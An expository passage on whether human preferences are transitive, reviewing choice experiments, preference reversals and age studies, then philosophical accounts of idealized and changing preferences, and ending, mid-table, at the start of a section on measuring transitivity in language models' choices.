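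The reported percentages work out to 67 people with a cycle, of whom 30 kept it intentionally and 11 corrected a mistake. The other 26 fitted neither description. Some, for example, removed the cycle but still did not want the rule, while others wanted the rule but kept a cycle. Fewer than half of the people with a cycle clearly defended it, but they outnumbered those who clearly corrected it.

#### Why the two experiments disagree

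Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had adopted a rule and then broken it. This left out anyone who rejected transitivity from the start and chose in a cycle. When Herweg and colleagues also left these people out, the share of intentional violations fell from 73% to 43%.

The remaining gap is also smaller than it looks. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, only 2 of the 29 people (7%) who resolved a conflict over transitivity did so by dropping the rule. But if we count only cycles among three lotteries, as in the German study, the figure is 2 out of 7 (29%). With such small numbers, 29% and 43% are compatible.

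The word "intentional" may also be too strong. A person who turned down the rule in the first stage, chose in a cycle and then changed nothing counts as having violated transitivity intentionally. They might have thought about the cycle and accepted it, or they might have wanted to finish the experiment. They may also have turned down the rule because they like making their own choices. Herweg and colleagues point out that in 29% of the intentional violations, across all four axioms, people had changed their answer about the rule, which suggests some thought, but in the other 71% they had not.

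Regret does not seem to explain the result either. Herweg and colleagues showed the same lotteries to 112 other people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists each lottery's prizes without showing which prize in one goes with which prize in the other, so participants could not see what they would have won with the other lottery. Even so, 83% of the clear violations of transitivity were intentional. Herweg and colleagues take this as a sign that their finding is robust. But if regret is not the explanation, the best reason anyone had suggested for keeping these cycles is gone, and it is more likely that some people just left their answers alone.

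### Evidence from other axioms

Two studies by Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse (2024 and 2025) repeated Slovic and Tversky's 1974 work with larger samples and real payments. They tested independence, not transitivity. As in 1974, participants often stuck with choices that violated it after reading arguments that applied Savage's principle to those choices. This suggests that people don't simply give in when someone explains an axiom to them.

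Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used another method in a survey about investing for retirement. They asked people to make the same decision in different forms, showed them where their answers disagreed, and let them reconsider without stating an axiom. Herweg and colleagues describe this as a test of what independence implies for choices between simple and compound lotteries. On average, people revised their answers towards the axiom. This result conflicts with Humphrey and Kruse's, so how the experimenter presents the inconsistency seems to matter, at least for independence.

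Yoram Halevy and Guy Mayraz let people design procedures to carry out their investment decisions, which is closer to the first stage of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. People preferred using a procedure to making each decision themselves. This helps explain why so many people adopt a rule such as transitivity, but it is not evidence about how they respond to a cycle.

### Whether participants were trying to please the experimenter

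People who learn that they have broken a rule may change their answers because they think the experimenter wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck designed the control rules partly to detect this. Only 11% of participants adopted the control rule for transitivity, so most were not simply accepting every rule.

But participants could easily see that the control rule was silly, so they had no reason to think the experimenter wanted them to adopt it. The comparison rules out blind agreement, but people who wanted to look sensible would also adopt transitivity and reject its opposite. Benjamin and his co-authors made a similar criticism, and argued that the design gave people no reason, such as the prospect of regret, to reject an axiom. The silly rules may even have made the sensible ones look better. When Herweg and colleagues left out the silly rules, 68% of people adopted transitivity instead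 of 83%, although the picture explaining the rule was the same. The two experiments also differed in language, country and wording, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the silly rules.

The wording in the third stage matters too. Nielsen and Rehbeck told people that their choices were inconsistent with a rule they had selected, which could sound like a reprimand. Herweg and colleagues only reminded their participants of their choices and told them what the choice assistant would have picked.

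In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants were free to drop the rule or do nothing, and both their original and revised answers could affect their pay. In an additional task, almost half preferred being paid for their revised choices about transitivity to receiving an extra dollar. They decided this before revising, which suggests that they valued the chance to correct themselves and were not only being polite.

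In the online test of independence, people who did worse on a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the axiom as to drop it (36% and 17%). People who did better were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). This is less reassuring, because one might expect the opposite if corrections came mainly from careful thought. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds compared with 41 for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that they may have had a strong preference for following the axiom, or may have used it to settle choices they found hard. The pattern would be the same if they were deferring to the rule on the screen.

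These worries apply least to the questions about sure amounts, where it plainly makes no sense to choose $15 over a lottery but the same lottery over $16. They matter more for cycles among three lotteries, where a participant might have a reason for each choice and still revise one out of deference. To tell whether participants are convinced or only deferring, experimenters could give them the best arguments on both sides, as Slovic and Tversky did for the sure-thing principle. Neither Nielsen and Rehbeck nor Herweg and colleagues did this for transitivity. Their participants saw a cycle and a rule against it, but heard neither the money-pump argument nor a defence of cyclic preferences.

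## Whether repetition, experience and age make choices more consistent

People who correct a cycle after an experimenter points it out may only be deferring to the experimenter. That worry doesn't arise if they become more consistent without prompting. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott argued that practice should have this effect. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that each person has coherent, stable preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar situation. According to the hypothesis, people find out what they want and choose accordingly once they have practice, feedback and enough at stake.

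Daniel Kahneman, Paul Slovic and other psychologists have argued instead that people often have no existing preference to find, and construct one when they have to choose. The preference they construct can then depend on how the question is worded or on what they happen to be thinking about.

Choices could become more consistent with practice whether people discover their preferences or construct them, since a person might learn what they wanted all along or might settle on an answer and stick to it. Plott's hypothesis that people discover their preferences also requires the effect of a misleading first impression to wear off. If people construct their preferences, that impression could permanently affect the ranking they end up with.

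### Repeating the same choices

Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether people become more consistent through repetition alone. The 308 participants, in St Andrews and Bonn, chose among seven lotteries with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. The experiment let participants put off a choice at a small cost. The 15 menus consisted of nine pairs, four sets of three and two sets of four. Everyone saw each menu five times, for a total of 75 decisions.

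Participants got no feedback during the experiment. At the end, the experimenters drew one of the 75 decisions at random and played out the chosen lottery. Anyone who had put off that decision had to make it then, and lost 50 pence or cents. Nobody could leave with their winnings in the first hour, so participants had little reason to rush. The menus came in the same order in the first and last rounds, and in a random order in the rounds between.

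| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 choices fit one strict ranking | 34% | 42% | 46.5% | 52% | 57.5% |
| Violated transitivity at least once | 25% | 22% | 21% | 18% | 12% |
| Chose A over B from one menu and B over A from another | 60% | 49% | 44.5% | 38.5% | 31.5% |
| Put off at least one choice | 16% | 15% | 15% | 15.5% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 s | 13.3 s | 10.7 s | 9.4 s | 8.1 s |

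The number of people whose choices maximised some utility function with no ties (top row) rose from 106 to 177, and the number who violated transitivity fell from 77 to 36. The first condition is stricter than transitivity. In the first round, three quarters of the participants satisfied transitivity, but only a third made choices that fitted a single ranking. Many of those whose choices did not fit one changed their preference between two lotteries when the menu also contained a third or fourth, and much of the improvement came from people doing this less often.

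Most people's choices were already much more transitive than random choices would be. Across all five rounds, 430 of 7,700 sets of three choices (5.6%) violated transitivity, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Violations were most common (8.8%) among three lotteries that had the same average payout but increasing risk. Dohmen and Gerasimou point out that a person who doesn't care about risk would be indifferent between these and might pick any of them. Violations were rarest (1.2%) when one of the three lotteries was plainly worse than the other two.

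#### All five rounds together

Dohmen and Gerasimou also combined each person's five answers to every menu. If someone sometimes chose A and sometimes chose B from the same pair, they treated the person as indifferent between the two. By this measure, 80 people (26%) followed a single complete and transitive ranking in all 75 decisions. Of these, 34 had strict preferences throughout, and the other 46 passed only because indifference was allowed. Three quarters of the participants failed the test even with this allowance, although Davidson and Marschak had feared that allowing for indifference would make it appear everywhere.

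When each person's choices were combined across the five rounds, 152 people violated transitivity somewhere, but nobody showed a strict cycle. A strict cycle required the same three cyclic choices in every round. Someone who favours each lottery in a cycle over the next 85% of the time, about as regularly as the most consistent of Tversky's participants, would have only about a 9% chance of following the cycle in all 15 answers. Unlike Tversky, Dohmen and Gerasimou also didn't space their lotteries to tempt people into ignoring small differences. The result is good evidence against rigid cycles among these lotteries, but weak evidence against less regular ones.

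It is also hard to tell whether someone whose answers vary is indifferent or has a ranking that changes. Of the 80 consistent people, 65 fit both explanations, because they also met two conditions that any mixture of orderings must satisfy. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025), a revised version of the paper, used decision times to try to separate the two. The 15 people who fit only the stable-preference explanation decided faster (a median of 7.2 seconds, against 8.6 for the other 65). Using their speed as a benchmark, Dohmen and Gerasimou estimate that changing rankings better describe roughly 35% of these 65. A difference of a second or so is weak evidence for this estimate.

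#### What the participants learned

At the end, the experimenters asked people which lottery they now preferred in every pair where their first-round and last-round choices differed, without saying which choice had come first. In 71% of these cases people preferred the lottery they had chosen last, in 25.5% the one they had chosen first, and in the rest they didn't know. Dohmen and Gerasimou take this, together with the faster decisions, as a sign that people were learning their preferences, but they leave open whether people discovered or constructed them. The last choice was also the one people were most likely to remember.

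The steady rate of deferral doesn't fit well with Plott's view that practice reveals a preference that was there from the start. If he were right, fewer people should pay to avoid choosing as the experiment goes on, but about 15% still did so in the last round. One pair accounted for 192 of the 486 deferrals, and 20 people deferred on it all five times. The two lotteries in this pair had the same average payout, and neither was clearly safer, so perhaps these people could not rank them. But the pair also had the most awkward probabilities, such as 22.5%, and some of the lowest stakes, so some people may have decided that choosing wasn't worth the effort.

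Earlier experiments on repetition, which Dohmen and Gerasimou review, had mixed results. John Hey showed 53 people the same 100 pairs of lotteries in five sessions on different days, and found no evidence that they became more rational. In a 2006 study of 52 students, Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker found that choices moved towards expected utility theory in the group that saw each chosen lottery played out, but not in the group that only repeated the task. In 2015, Birnbaum and Schmidt found that violations of the theory fell over four repetitions without feedback. The last two experiments are evidence that practice can make choices more consistent, but they tested independence and related conditions, not transitivity.

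### Exploitation and markets

Losing money is a stronger form of feedback. Economists have studied its effects mainly through preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Typically they choose the bet with a good chance of a modest prize and put the higher price on the one with a small chance of a large prize.

In an interview from the early research, a participant preferred bet B to bet A, but valued B at 400 points and A at 550. If these prices are what the bets are worth to the participant, the preferences form a cycle:

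Bet B ≻ bet A ∼ 550 points ≻ 400 points ∼ bet B

A trader could sell A to the participant for 550 points, exchange it for B and buy B back for 400, gaining 150 points each time.

But people can reverse their preferences without having cyclic preferences. They may misprice the bets, for instance by starting from the large prize and not reducing it enough for the small chance of winning. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman compared choices between bets, choices between bets and sums of money, and stated prices. They attributed only about a tenth of reversals to intransitivity, and most of the rest to people overpricing the bet with the large prize. Experiments on preference reversals therefore mainly test whether a person's prices agree with their choices.

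Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, carried out the trader's scheme against participants whose prices and choices conflicted, and the reversals soon became much rarer. This supports a common defence of economic theory, that markets teach people to be consistent by making inconsistency expensive. However, a participant can stop the losses by lowering the price of A, raising the price of B or choosing A over B, and the losses don't show which answer was the mistake. Someone who makes one of these changes at random will be safe from the trader without having learned what the bets are worth to them.

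Other experimenters had people bid for bets in auctions in which the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Reversals appeared in the first auction, even though people received immediate feedback and could earn money. By the fifth, people's bids generally agreed with their choices. People who set prices on their own started out much like the bidders, but their results differed from the bidders' by the fifth repetition, so something about the auction besides practice seems to matter. In a later experiment, reversals also disappeared when people first watched a series of lotteries played out. These people had lost nothing to a trader, so reversals can disappear without exploitation. They may have learned how rarely the large prize comes up, which would be closer to the process Plott had in mind.

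### Age and schooling

Children get a great deal of practice at choosing as they grow up. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, compared 31 second graders (aged about 7), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates (about 21). Each participant chose one combination of juice boxes and bags of crisps from each of 11 lists, and received one of the combinations they chose.

The study tested a condition called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Suppose a child chooses three juices and two bags of crisps from a list that also includes two juices and four bags. From another list, the child chooses two juices and three bags, when four juices and two bags are available. If more is always better, these two choices form a cycle:

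- The child chose 3 juices and 2 bags over 2 juices and 4 bags.
- 2 juices and 4 bags are better than 2 juices and 3 bags.
- The child chose 2 juices and 3 bags over 4 juices and 2 bags.
- 4 juices and 2 bags are better than 3 juices and 2 bags.

GARP therefore combines transitivity with the assumption that people always prefer more to less. As Nitsch et al. (2022) describe it, someone who has chosen A over B even though A cost more should never choose B over A when A costs no more than B. A child who is full after one bag of crisps could fail the test without having cyclic preferences.

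On average, second graders made 4.3 choices that violated the axiom, sixth graders 2.1 and undergraduates 2.0. Choosing at random would have produced between eight and nine. About a quarter of the second graders and three fifths of the sixth graders had no violations. Consistency on this task improved between ages 7 and 11 but hardly changed after that, even though the undergraduates were a more select group. Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a harder test might show a larger improvement in later years.

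Participants could go through the lists a second time and change their choices, and they had another chance to change the choice that counted. Second graders changed two choices on average, and those who changed more tended to end with fewer violations, given the number they started with. Changes made no significant difference for the older groups. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that older participants changed their answers when they had no strong preference.

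A comparison between age groups cannot separate the effect of schooling from that of growing up. A randomised trial in Malawi, which Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues published in 2018, comes closer to isolating the effect of schooling. According to *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, the researchers selected classrooms at random and offered the girls in them a year of school fees and small cash payments. The support was worth about $70 per student and depended on staying in school. Four years later, 2,812 women who had been in the 9th or 10th grade did exercises in which they divided money between risky options or between earlier and later dates.

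The researchers scored how closely each person's decisions matched those of someone maximising a utility function, again a revealed-preference test that covers more than transitivity. Among those who had been in 9th grade, the support raised scores by 3.3 percentage points for decisions about risk and 3.1 for decisions about time, or about 4% in each case. It made no difference for those who had been in 10th grade. The support also improved the younger girls' education much more, making them less likely to drop out and more likely to pass their exams, which is consistent with schooling having caused the gain. But the programme provided cash as well as paying fees, so the money may have contributed in other ways. Measured changes in cognitive ability, personality and economic preferences accounted for only about a third of the effect on decisions.

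### Consistency without discovery

Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their experiment on graduate students and economics faculty to see how consistent adults could be. Most chose combinations at the ends of the lists because they knew this guaranteed a perfect score for consistency. They said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred, so their choices revealed little about their tastes in snacks.

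#### Coherent arbitrariness

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed that people can rank products consistently even when an arbitrary number influences how much they will pay. Business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. They wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the upper half offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the product, than those in the lower half. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines, and more for the keyboard than for a trackball.

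In another experiment, people named the payment they would require to listen to an unpleasant noise. The researchers first asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. On average, the first group then asked for about 40 cents and the second for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The gap between the groups did not fade as they heard and priced more of the noises, even though they now knew what the experience was like. When people bid against one another for the chance to be paid, bids within each group became more alike, but the gap between the groups remained.

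These results are a problem for Plott's view because an arbitrary starting point continued to affect people's prices despite both practice and a market. If the offer for listening to a noise is 50 cents, a person who wants 40 cents accepts and a person who wants 60 refuses, yet each can give perfectly consistent answers about every other duration and payment. Ariely and his colleagues tested whether prices moved in a sensible direction, which tests transitivity only indirectly, since people who price everything on a single scale will usually have transitive preferences.

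The size of the effect is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis also found only weak effects of arbitrary prices in experiments with other goods. If such effects are usually small, people may often have a rough idea of what things are worth to them, even if they construct the exact figure only when asked.

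#### Preferences that change because of a choice

Choosing may itself create a preference. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two products as a gift, and then asked them to rate the products again. They rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people reduce by deciding they didn't want it much.

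Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this result could appear without any change in preferences. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a lamp at 5 each, but her ratings are imprecise and she really likes the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 4. She chooses the toaster. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be closer to 6 and 4, so she will seem to like the toaster more and the lamp less than before, even though her choice only reflected a preference she already had. Chen and Risen confirmed the problem by having people rate the options twice before choosing. The ratings still spread apart in the direction of the later choice, even though people had not yet made it.

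Later experiments have dealt with this criticism in two ways. Some compare people who choose between the two ratings with people who choose after both, and count only the extra spread in the first group as an effect of choosing. Others prevent the choice from revealing what people already preferred. In an experiment that Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan published in 2010, people rated holiday destinations and then chose between pairs of them that they believed were appearing on a screen too briefly to see. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols, and the researchers assigned the destinations afterwards. People still rated the destinations they thought they had chosen more highly than before, but not when a computer made the choice. A 2021 meta-analysis of about forty studies with designs that avoid Chen and Risen's problem found a moderate average effect of about 0.4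 standard deviations.

These experiments measured ratings, but an effect of this kind could also make choices transitive. Suppose someone rates A, B and C equally and chooses A over B by tossing a coin, and that this choice raises A's rating by a point and lowers B's by a point. If the next choice is between B and C, the person chooses C, which now has the higher rating. That choice raises C to A's level, and B comes last whichever of A and C the person then chooses. If the next choice is between A and C instead, the person chooses A, which comes first whatever the person chooses between B and C. The three choices never form a cycle, whereas independent coin tosses sometimes would, but the resulting ranking depends on the first coin toss.

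Some of the improvement in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment could have come about in this way. Remembering and repeating old answers would not explain it, because that would have preserved the violations of the first round. People chose a different lottery in the last round than in the first in about 18% of pairs. They may have been correcting early mistakes, as Plott would say, or moving towards lotteries they had come to favour by choosing them. An experimenter could find out by determining some of the early choices at random, as in the experiment with holiday destinations, and checking whether those choices still affected people's rankings several rounds later.

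## Whether preferences formed after experience deserve more weight

In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, people whose first and last choices differed usually preferred the lottery they had chosen last. But a preference is not better just because it came later. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Deborah, who is deciding whether to try for a baby now or in three months. She has a virus that would very probably give a child conceived now an aggressive cancer at around forty. In three months the risk will be gone, so she prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love her child and prefer having had that child to having had any other. That later preference would be sincere, but it seems a poor reason to conceive now.

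In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the novel would fall short of them, and she would wish she had not written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are, and she will wish she had. She therefore cannot decide by asking which option she will prefer afterwards.

### Preferences under full information

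On one influential view, the preferences that count are those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. What people actually want can be a poor guide to what is good for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste.

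In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the appropriate time, and sees which desires survive. Someone who dislikes all dogs because one bit them in childhood might find that the dislike fades as they dwell on how rarely dogs bite. Nobody tells them what to want, and if the dislike survives, Brandt counts it as rational. He required only the information available in the person's own time, so which desires count as rational could depend on when the person lives.

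Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what their fully informed self would want them to want in their actual situation. The informed self should act as an adviser rather than a model to copy, because the two selves have different needs. For example, someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but their fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look, as the blogger crazy88 and a co-author point out in a 2013 essay.

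Full information might also help someone with cyclic preferences decide which one to give up, something counting reversals often cannot do. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines Francene, whose preferences between holidays in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles form a cycle that costs her money. Carlsmith supposes that if she thought about this, she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last. Other rankings would also stop the losses, but learning that she had been wrong about Los Angeles would give her a reason to choose this one.

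In 2005 David Enoch questioned whether people have any reason to favour informed desires over actual ones if they think that our own desires determine what is good for us. He used the example of changing a watch's batteries, which we do because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, any reading would do. Sobel replies that people can be right or wrong about what each option would be like, and that someone who wants an option because they misunderstand it wants, in a sense, something else. He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate and vary the order of the flavours without having any view about which flavour should win.

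On this view, experience improves a preference to the extent that it gives the person a more accurate idea of the options. Deborah's case is different because her bond with the child would not correct any mistake she now makes about the cancer.

### Whether anyone could know every life

Sobel had earlier been one of the main critics of full-information accounts, calling the approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as they otherwise would have. For example, nobody could compare all the first kisses they might have had, because after the first one the others would no longer be first kisses. An adviser who lived many lives in a row would have the same problem, and their opinion of each life could depend on the order in which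 they lived them.

The adviser might instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. According to crazy88's summary, Sobel had several objections to this:

- Suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and the adviser would judge it from a viewpoint that all the other lives had shaped.
- The process might drive the adviser mad.
- After such a wealth of experience, the adviser might look on an ordinary life as we would look on life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

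Sobel also pointed out that even a fully informed person's outlook may change over time. There would then be many advisers, who might disagree.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, made two related objections, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review. One is that a person may not care what the adviser wants. For example, the adviser must empathise with friends to understand how hearing about their faults hurts them, but a person who lacks empathy may be unmoved by what such an adviser wants. This matters because, as Loeb (1995) observes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, much of the appeal of full-information theories is that they connect a person's good with their own motivations.

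Rosati also objects that the adviser may be impossible. To fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity to them, the adviser would have to change character completely between the two. It would then have no personality of its own on which to base a preference for either life.

Norlin replies that these arguments threaten only accounts that require complete information. We could ask instead what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) similarly limits Railton's adviser, who can reasonably want a person to want something only if the person could rationally come to want it. That depends on what the adviser could communicate to them. These limits make the adviser less alien, but they also mean that a person's good may exclude a life they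 would have loved but cannot now understand.

Crazy88 and their co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, in which versions of the person who have lived different lives vote and trade with one another. This way, nobody has to hold every experience or lose any memories. But no member has the experience to compare their own life with all the others, and the outcome may depend on which versions are included. If the members simply voted on each pair of lives, they could also produce a cycle like that of Condorcet's three voters.

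One could avoid the cycle by counting only the preferences that all the informed versions of a person share. These shared preferences are transitive if each version's preferences are, but they don't rank options on which the versions disagree. On this view, neither of two very different lives may be better for a person, even though each version who has lived one of them clearly prefers one to the other.

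### How the order of reflection can matter

Reflection can also lead to different rankings depending on where it starts. Suppose Mr. S reviews his three preferences between contracts one at a time and keeps each one unless it conflicts with those he has already confirmed.

| Order of review | Preference he drops | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, then B ≻ C, then C ≻ A | C ≻ A | A ≻ B ≻ C |
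| B ≻ C, then C ≻ A, then A ≻ B | A ≻ B | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| C ≻ A, then A ≻ B, then B ≻ C | B ≻ C | C ≻ A ≻ B |

He considers the same preferences by the same rule each time, and always ends with a transitive ranking, but a different contract comes first.

Carlsmith thinks that even a person who eventually read every book and had every experience might end up with values that depend on which books and experiences came first. That person could know all the facts and still not know how to settle a conflict between two things they want for their own sake. They would need a procedure for that, and there are many. One might give more weight to simple principles and another to intuitions about particular cases, so the two procedures could produce different rankings.

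We might try to choose between procedures by asking which one the person would endorse after going through it. Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn him into an egoist. He might call the change brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it an insight afterwards. His later approval doesn't settle which description is right, because the novel produced that approval.

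Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that different procedures might lead to much the same values if a person went far enough. This is possible, but arbitrary first prices had a lasting effect in some experiments, which is a reason not to assume it. The second is that we can tolerate some disagreement. Hardly any informed version of a person would want to spend their life eating bricks, so the person can rule that out even if those versions disagree about much else. A reader of the essay suggested improving oneself in small steps, endorsing each before taking the next, but acknowledged that early steps could change the balance between conflicting desires. Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has final authority, and that people have to decide which ones to listen to.

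### Choices that change the chooser

An adviser who has lived both lives is especially hard to imagine when the choice involves an experience unlike any the person has had. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative and distinguishes two ways they can transform someone. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes the definitions: an experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without that kind of experience, and personally transformative if it changes their point of view enough to revise their core preferences.

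One of Paul's examples is having a first child. Beforehand, a woman cannot know what it will be like to be a parent to her own child, so she cannot work out how much she would value it. Having the child may also change what she values. Pettigrew, who was deciding whether to adopt when he wrote his book, had seen this change in friends who became parents. They liked their own friends no less than before, but they went from ranking time with friends above time with a new child to ranking it below.

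The first problem resembles ordinary uncertainty. The woman could use other parents' reports to estimate, say, a 70% chance that parenthood will be worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it will be worth 2. The average is 7.6, which she can compare with 6 for remaining childless. Paul objects that someone who decides this from other people's reports is not really choosing from her own point of view. Paul suggests that the woman could instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

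Neither approach solves the second problem. If parenthood is worth 10 to the person she would become but 4 to the person she is now, she still has to decide which number to use.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes using preferences from both before and after the experience. He treats a person at different times as a group of selves and combines their values, much as a society might combine the values of its members.

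Combining their rankings is difficult. A majority vote on each pair could produce a cycle, as in the parliament of informed selves, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. With three or more options, no method that turns every possible set of rankings into a single ordering can meet all of these conditions:

- If every self prefers A to B, the combined ranking puts A above B.
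- No single self decides the ranking in every case.
- How the combined ranking orders A and B depends only on how each self orders A and B.

Pettigrew rejects the last condition because it ignores how strongly each self prefers A or B. He gives each option a weighted average of its values to the different selves:

V(a) = α₁V₁(a) + α₂V₂(a) + … + αₙVₙ(a)

Here Vᵢ(a) is the value of option a to self i, and the weights αᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1. Each option gets one number, so the combined ranking is always transitive.

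His main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She now values making her own decisions a good deal, and police work would give her little chance to do so. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then fit police work slightly better than she now fits conservation. We can assume her values would stay the same if she chose conservation. Suppose also that she admired the police when she was younger, and that the values are as follows.

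| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self in that job | Equal weights | 20%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 5 | 8 | 8 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Police officer | 8 | 3 | 9 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

With equal weights she should choose conservation, but if her future self gets 60% of the weight she should join the police. Pettigrew thinks no self should have all the weight. If only her present values counted, she could outgrow them only if doing so served them. But if all that counted was how well a life would fit the values she would have in it, she should acquire whatever values were easiest to satisfy.

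One objection is that the utilities of different selves may not be comparable. We can rescale a person's utilities without changing their preferences. If we doubled all the numbers for Aneri's future self in the police, that self would still prefer the same things, but with equal weights the police would now score 9.7 and win. Arrow doubted that utilities could be compared between people, so he worked with rankings. Pettigrew argues that the selves of one person can share a scale. Even if he is right, Aneri still has to choose the weights, and transitivity gives her no reason to prefer one set over another.

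A critic could also say that a person's present values already include how much she cares about her past and future selves, so she doesn't need to combine them with her values at other times. Pettigrew accepts that this would be right if utilities only summarized a person's preferences. But he thinks people's values are more basic than their preferences and help to explain them, so one can still ask how much their values at other times should count.

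### The fox and the grapes

Counting only later values is most clearly dangerous when people come to want whatever they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called the resulting desires adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox forms a belief about the grapes that tasting one might correct, but Elster was mainly interested in cases where the desire itself changes. A fox that once ranked grapes above berries and berries above nuts might now rank berries first, nuts second and grapes last. Both rankings are complete and transitive, and the fox may be more content with the second.

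The second ranking seems to have less authority because the fox learned nothing about grapes except that they were out of reach. Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from learning and from deliberate change. Someone who prefers the country while living there, and the city after moving, may have learned what city life is like or may just prefer wherever they are. If they move back and their preference reverses again, adaptation is the better explanation. An example of deliberate change is a Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can have. Elster thought this compatible with autonomy because the person chooses the change, whereas adaptive preferences form unintentionally.

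These tests do not settle every case. A person with a chronic illness may come to prefer quiet evenings to travel because travel is now difficult, or because they have learned to enjoy something they had overlooked. If they recover and still prefer quiet evenings, that suggests they learned to enjoy them, but a preference that began as consolation can also become a habit. Brandt's procedure has the same weakness, since it counts any desire that persists after a person considers the relevant facts as rational, even if it persists only because it is deeply ingrained.

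Adaptation can even make cyclic preferences transitive. Suppose the fox at first prefers grapes to berries, berries to nuts, and nuts to grapes. After failing to reach the grapes, it comes to prefer berries to grapes and keeps its other two preferences, so its ranking is now berries ≻ nuts ≻ grapes. Nobody can run a money pump on this ranking, and the fox reversed only one preference, the minimum needed to remove the cycle. But it reversed that preference only because it could not reach the grapes.

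## Whether language models have transitive preferences

A language model is an AI system that produces text piece by piece, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Testing one avoids some of the problems of experiments on people. If researchers send each question separately, the model cannot see its earlier answers and repeat them. The model also does not change between questions, so a cycle in its choices cannot come from a change of mind.

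A language model can give different answers to the same question because it draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. Researchers therefore study the probability that a model chooses each option, as they do with people.

### Measuring a model's choices

The researchers show the model many pairs of options with short labels, such as 1 and 2, and require it to pick one from each pair. They can estimate the probability of each choice by asking about the same pair repeatedly and counting the answers. With some models they can read the choice probabilities directly, because when the answer is a single token, they are the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2".

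Researchers count a language model as preferring A to B if it picks A more than half the time, then check how many sets of three options form a cycle. They often also fit a score to each option, using the Bradley–Terry model or the similar Thurstone model. If scores fitted to some of the pairs predict the language model's choices on the remaining pairs, a single ranking describes those choices well.

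Many models also have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the question. An extreme case would be a model that ignores the content and always picks the first option. The effect of position bias on transitivity depends on how the experimenter orders the options.

| How the experimenter shows the pairs | What the choices look like |
|---|---|
| Each pair once, always in the order of one fixed list | A perfectly transitive ranking that copies the list |
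| Each pair once, in random order | Coin tosses, with cycles in 25% of triples |
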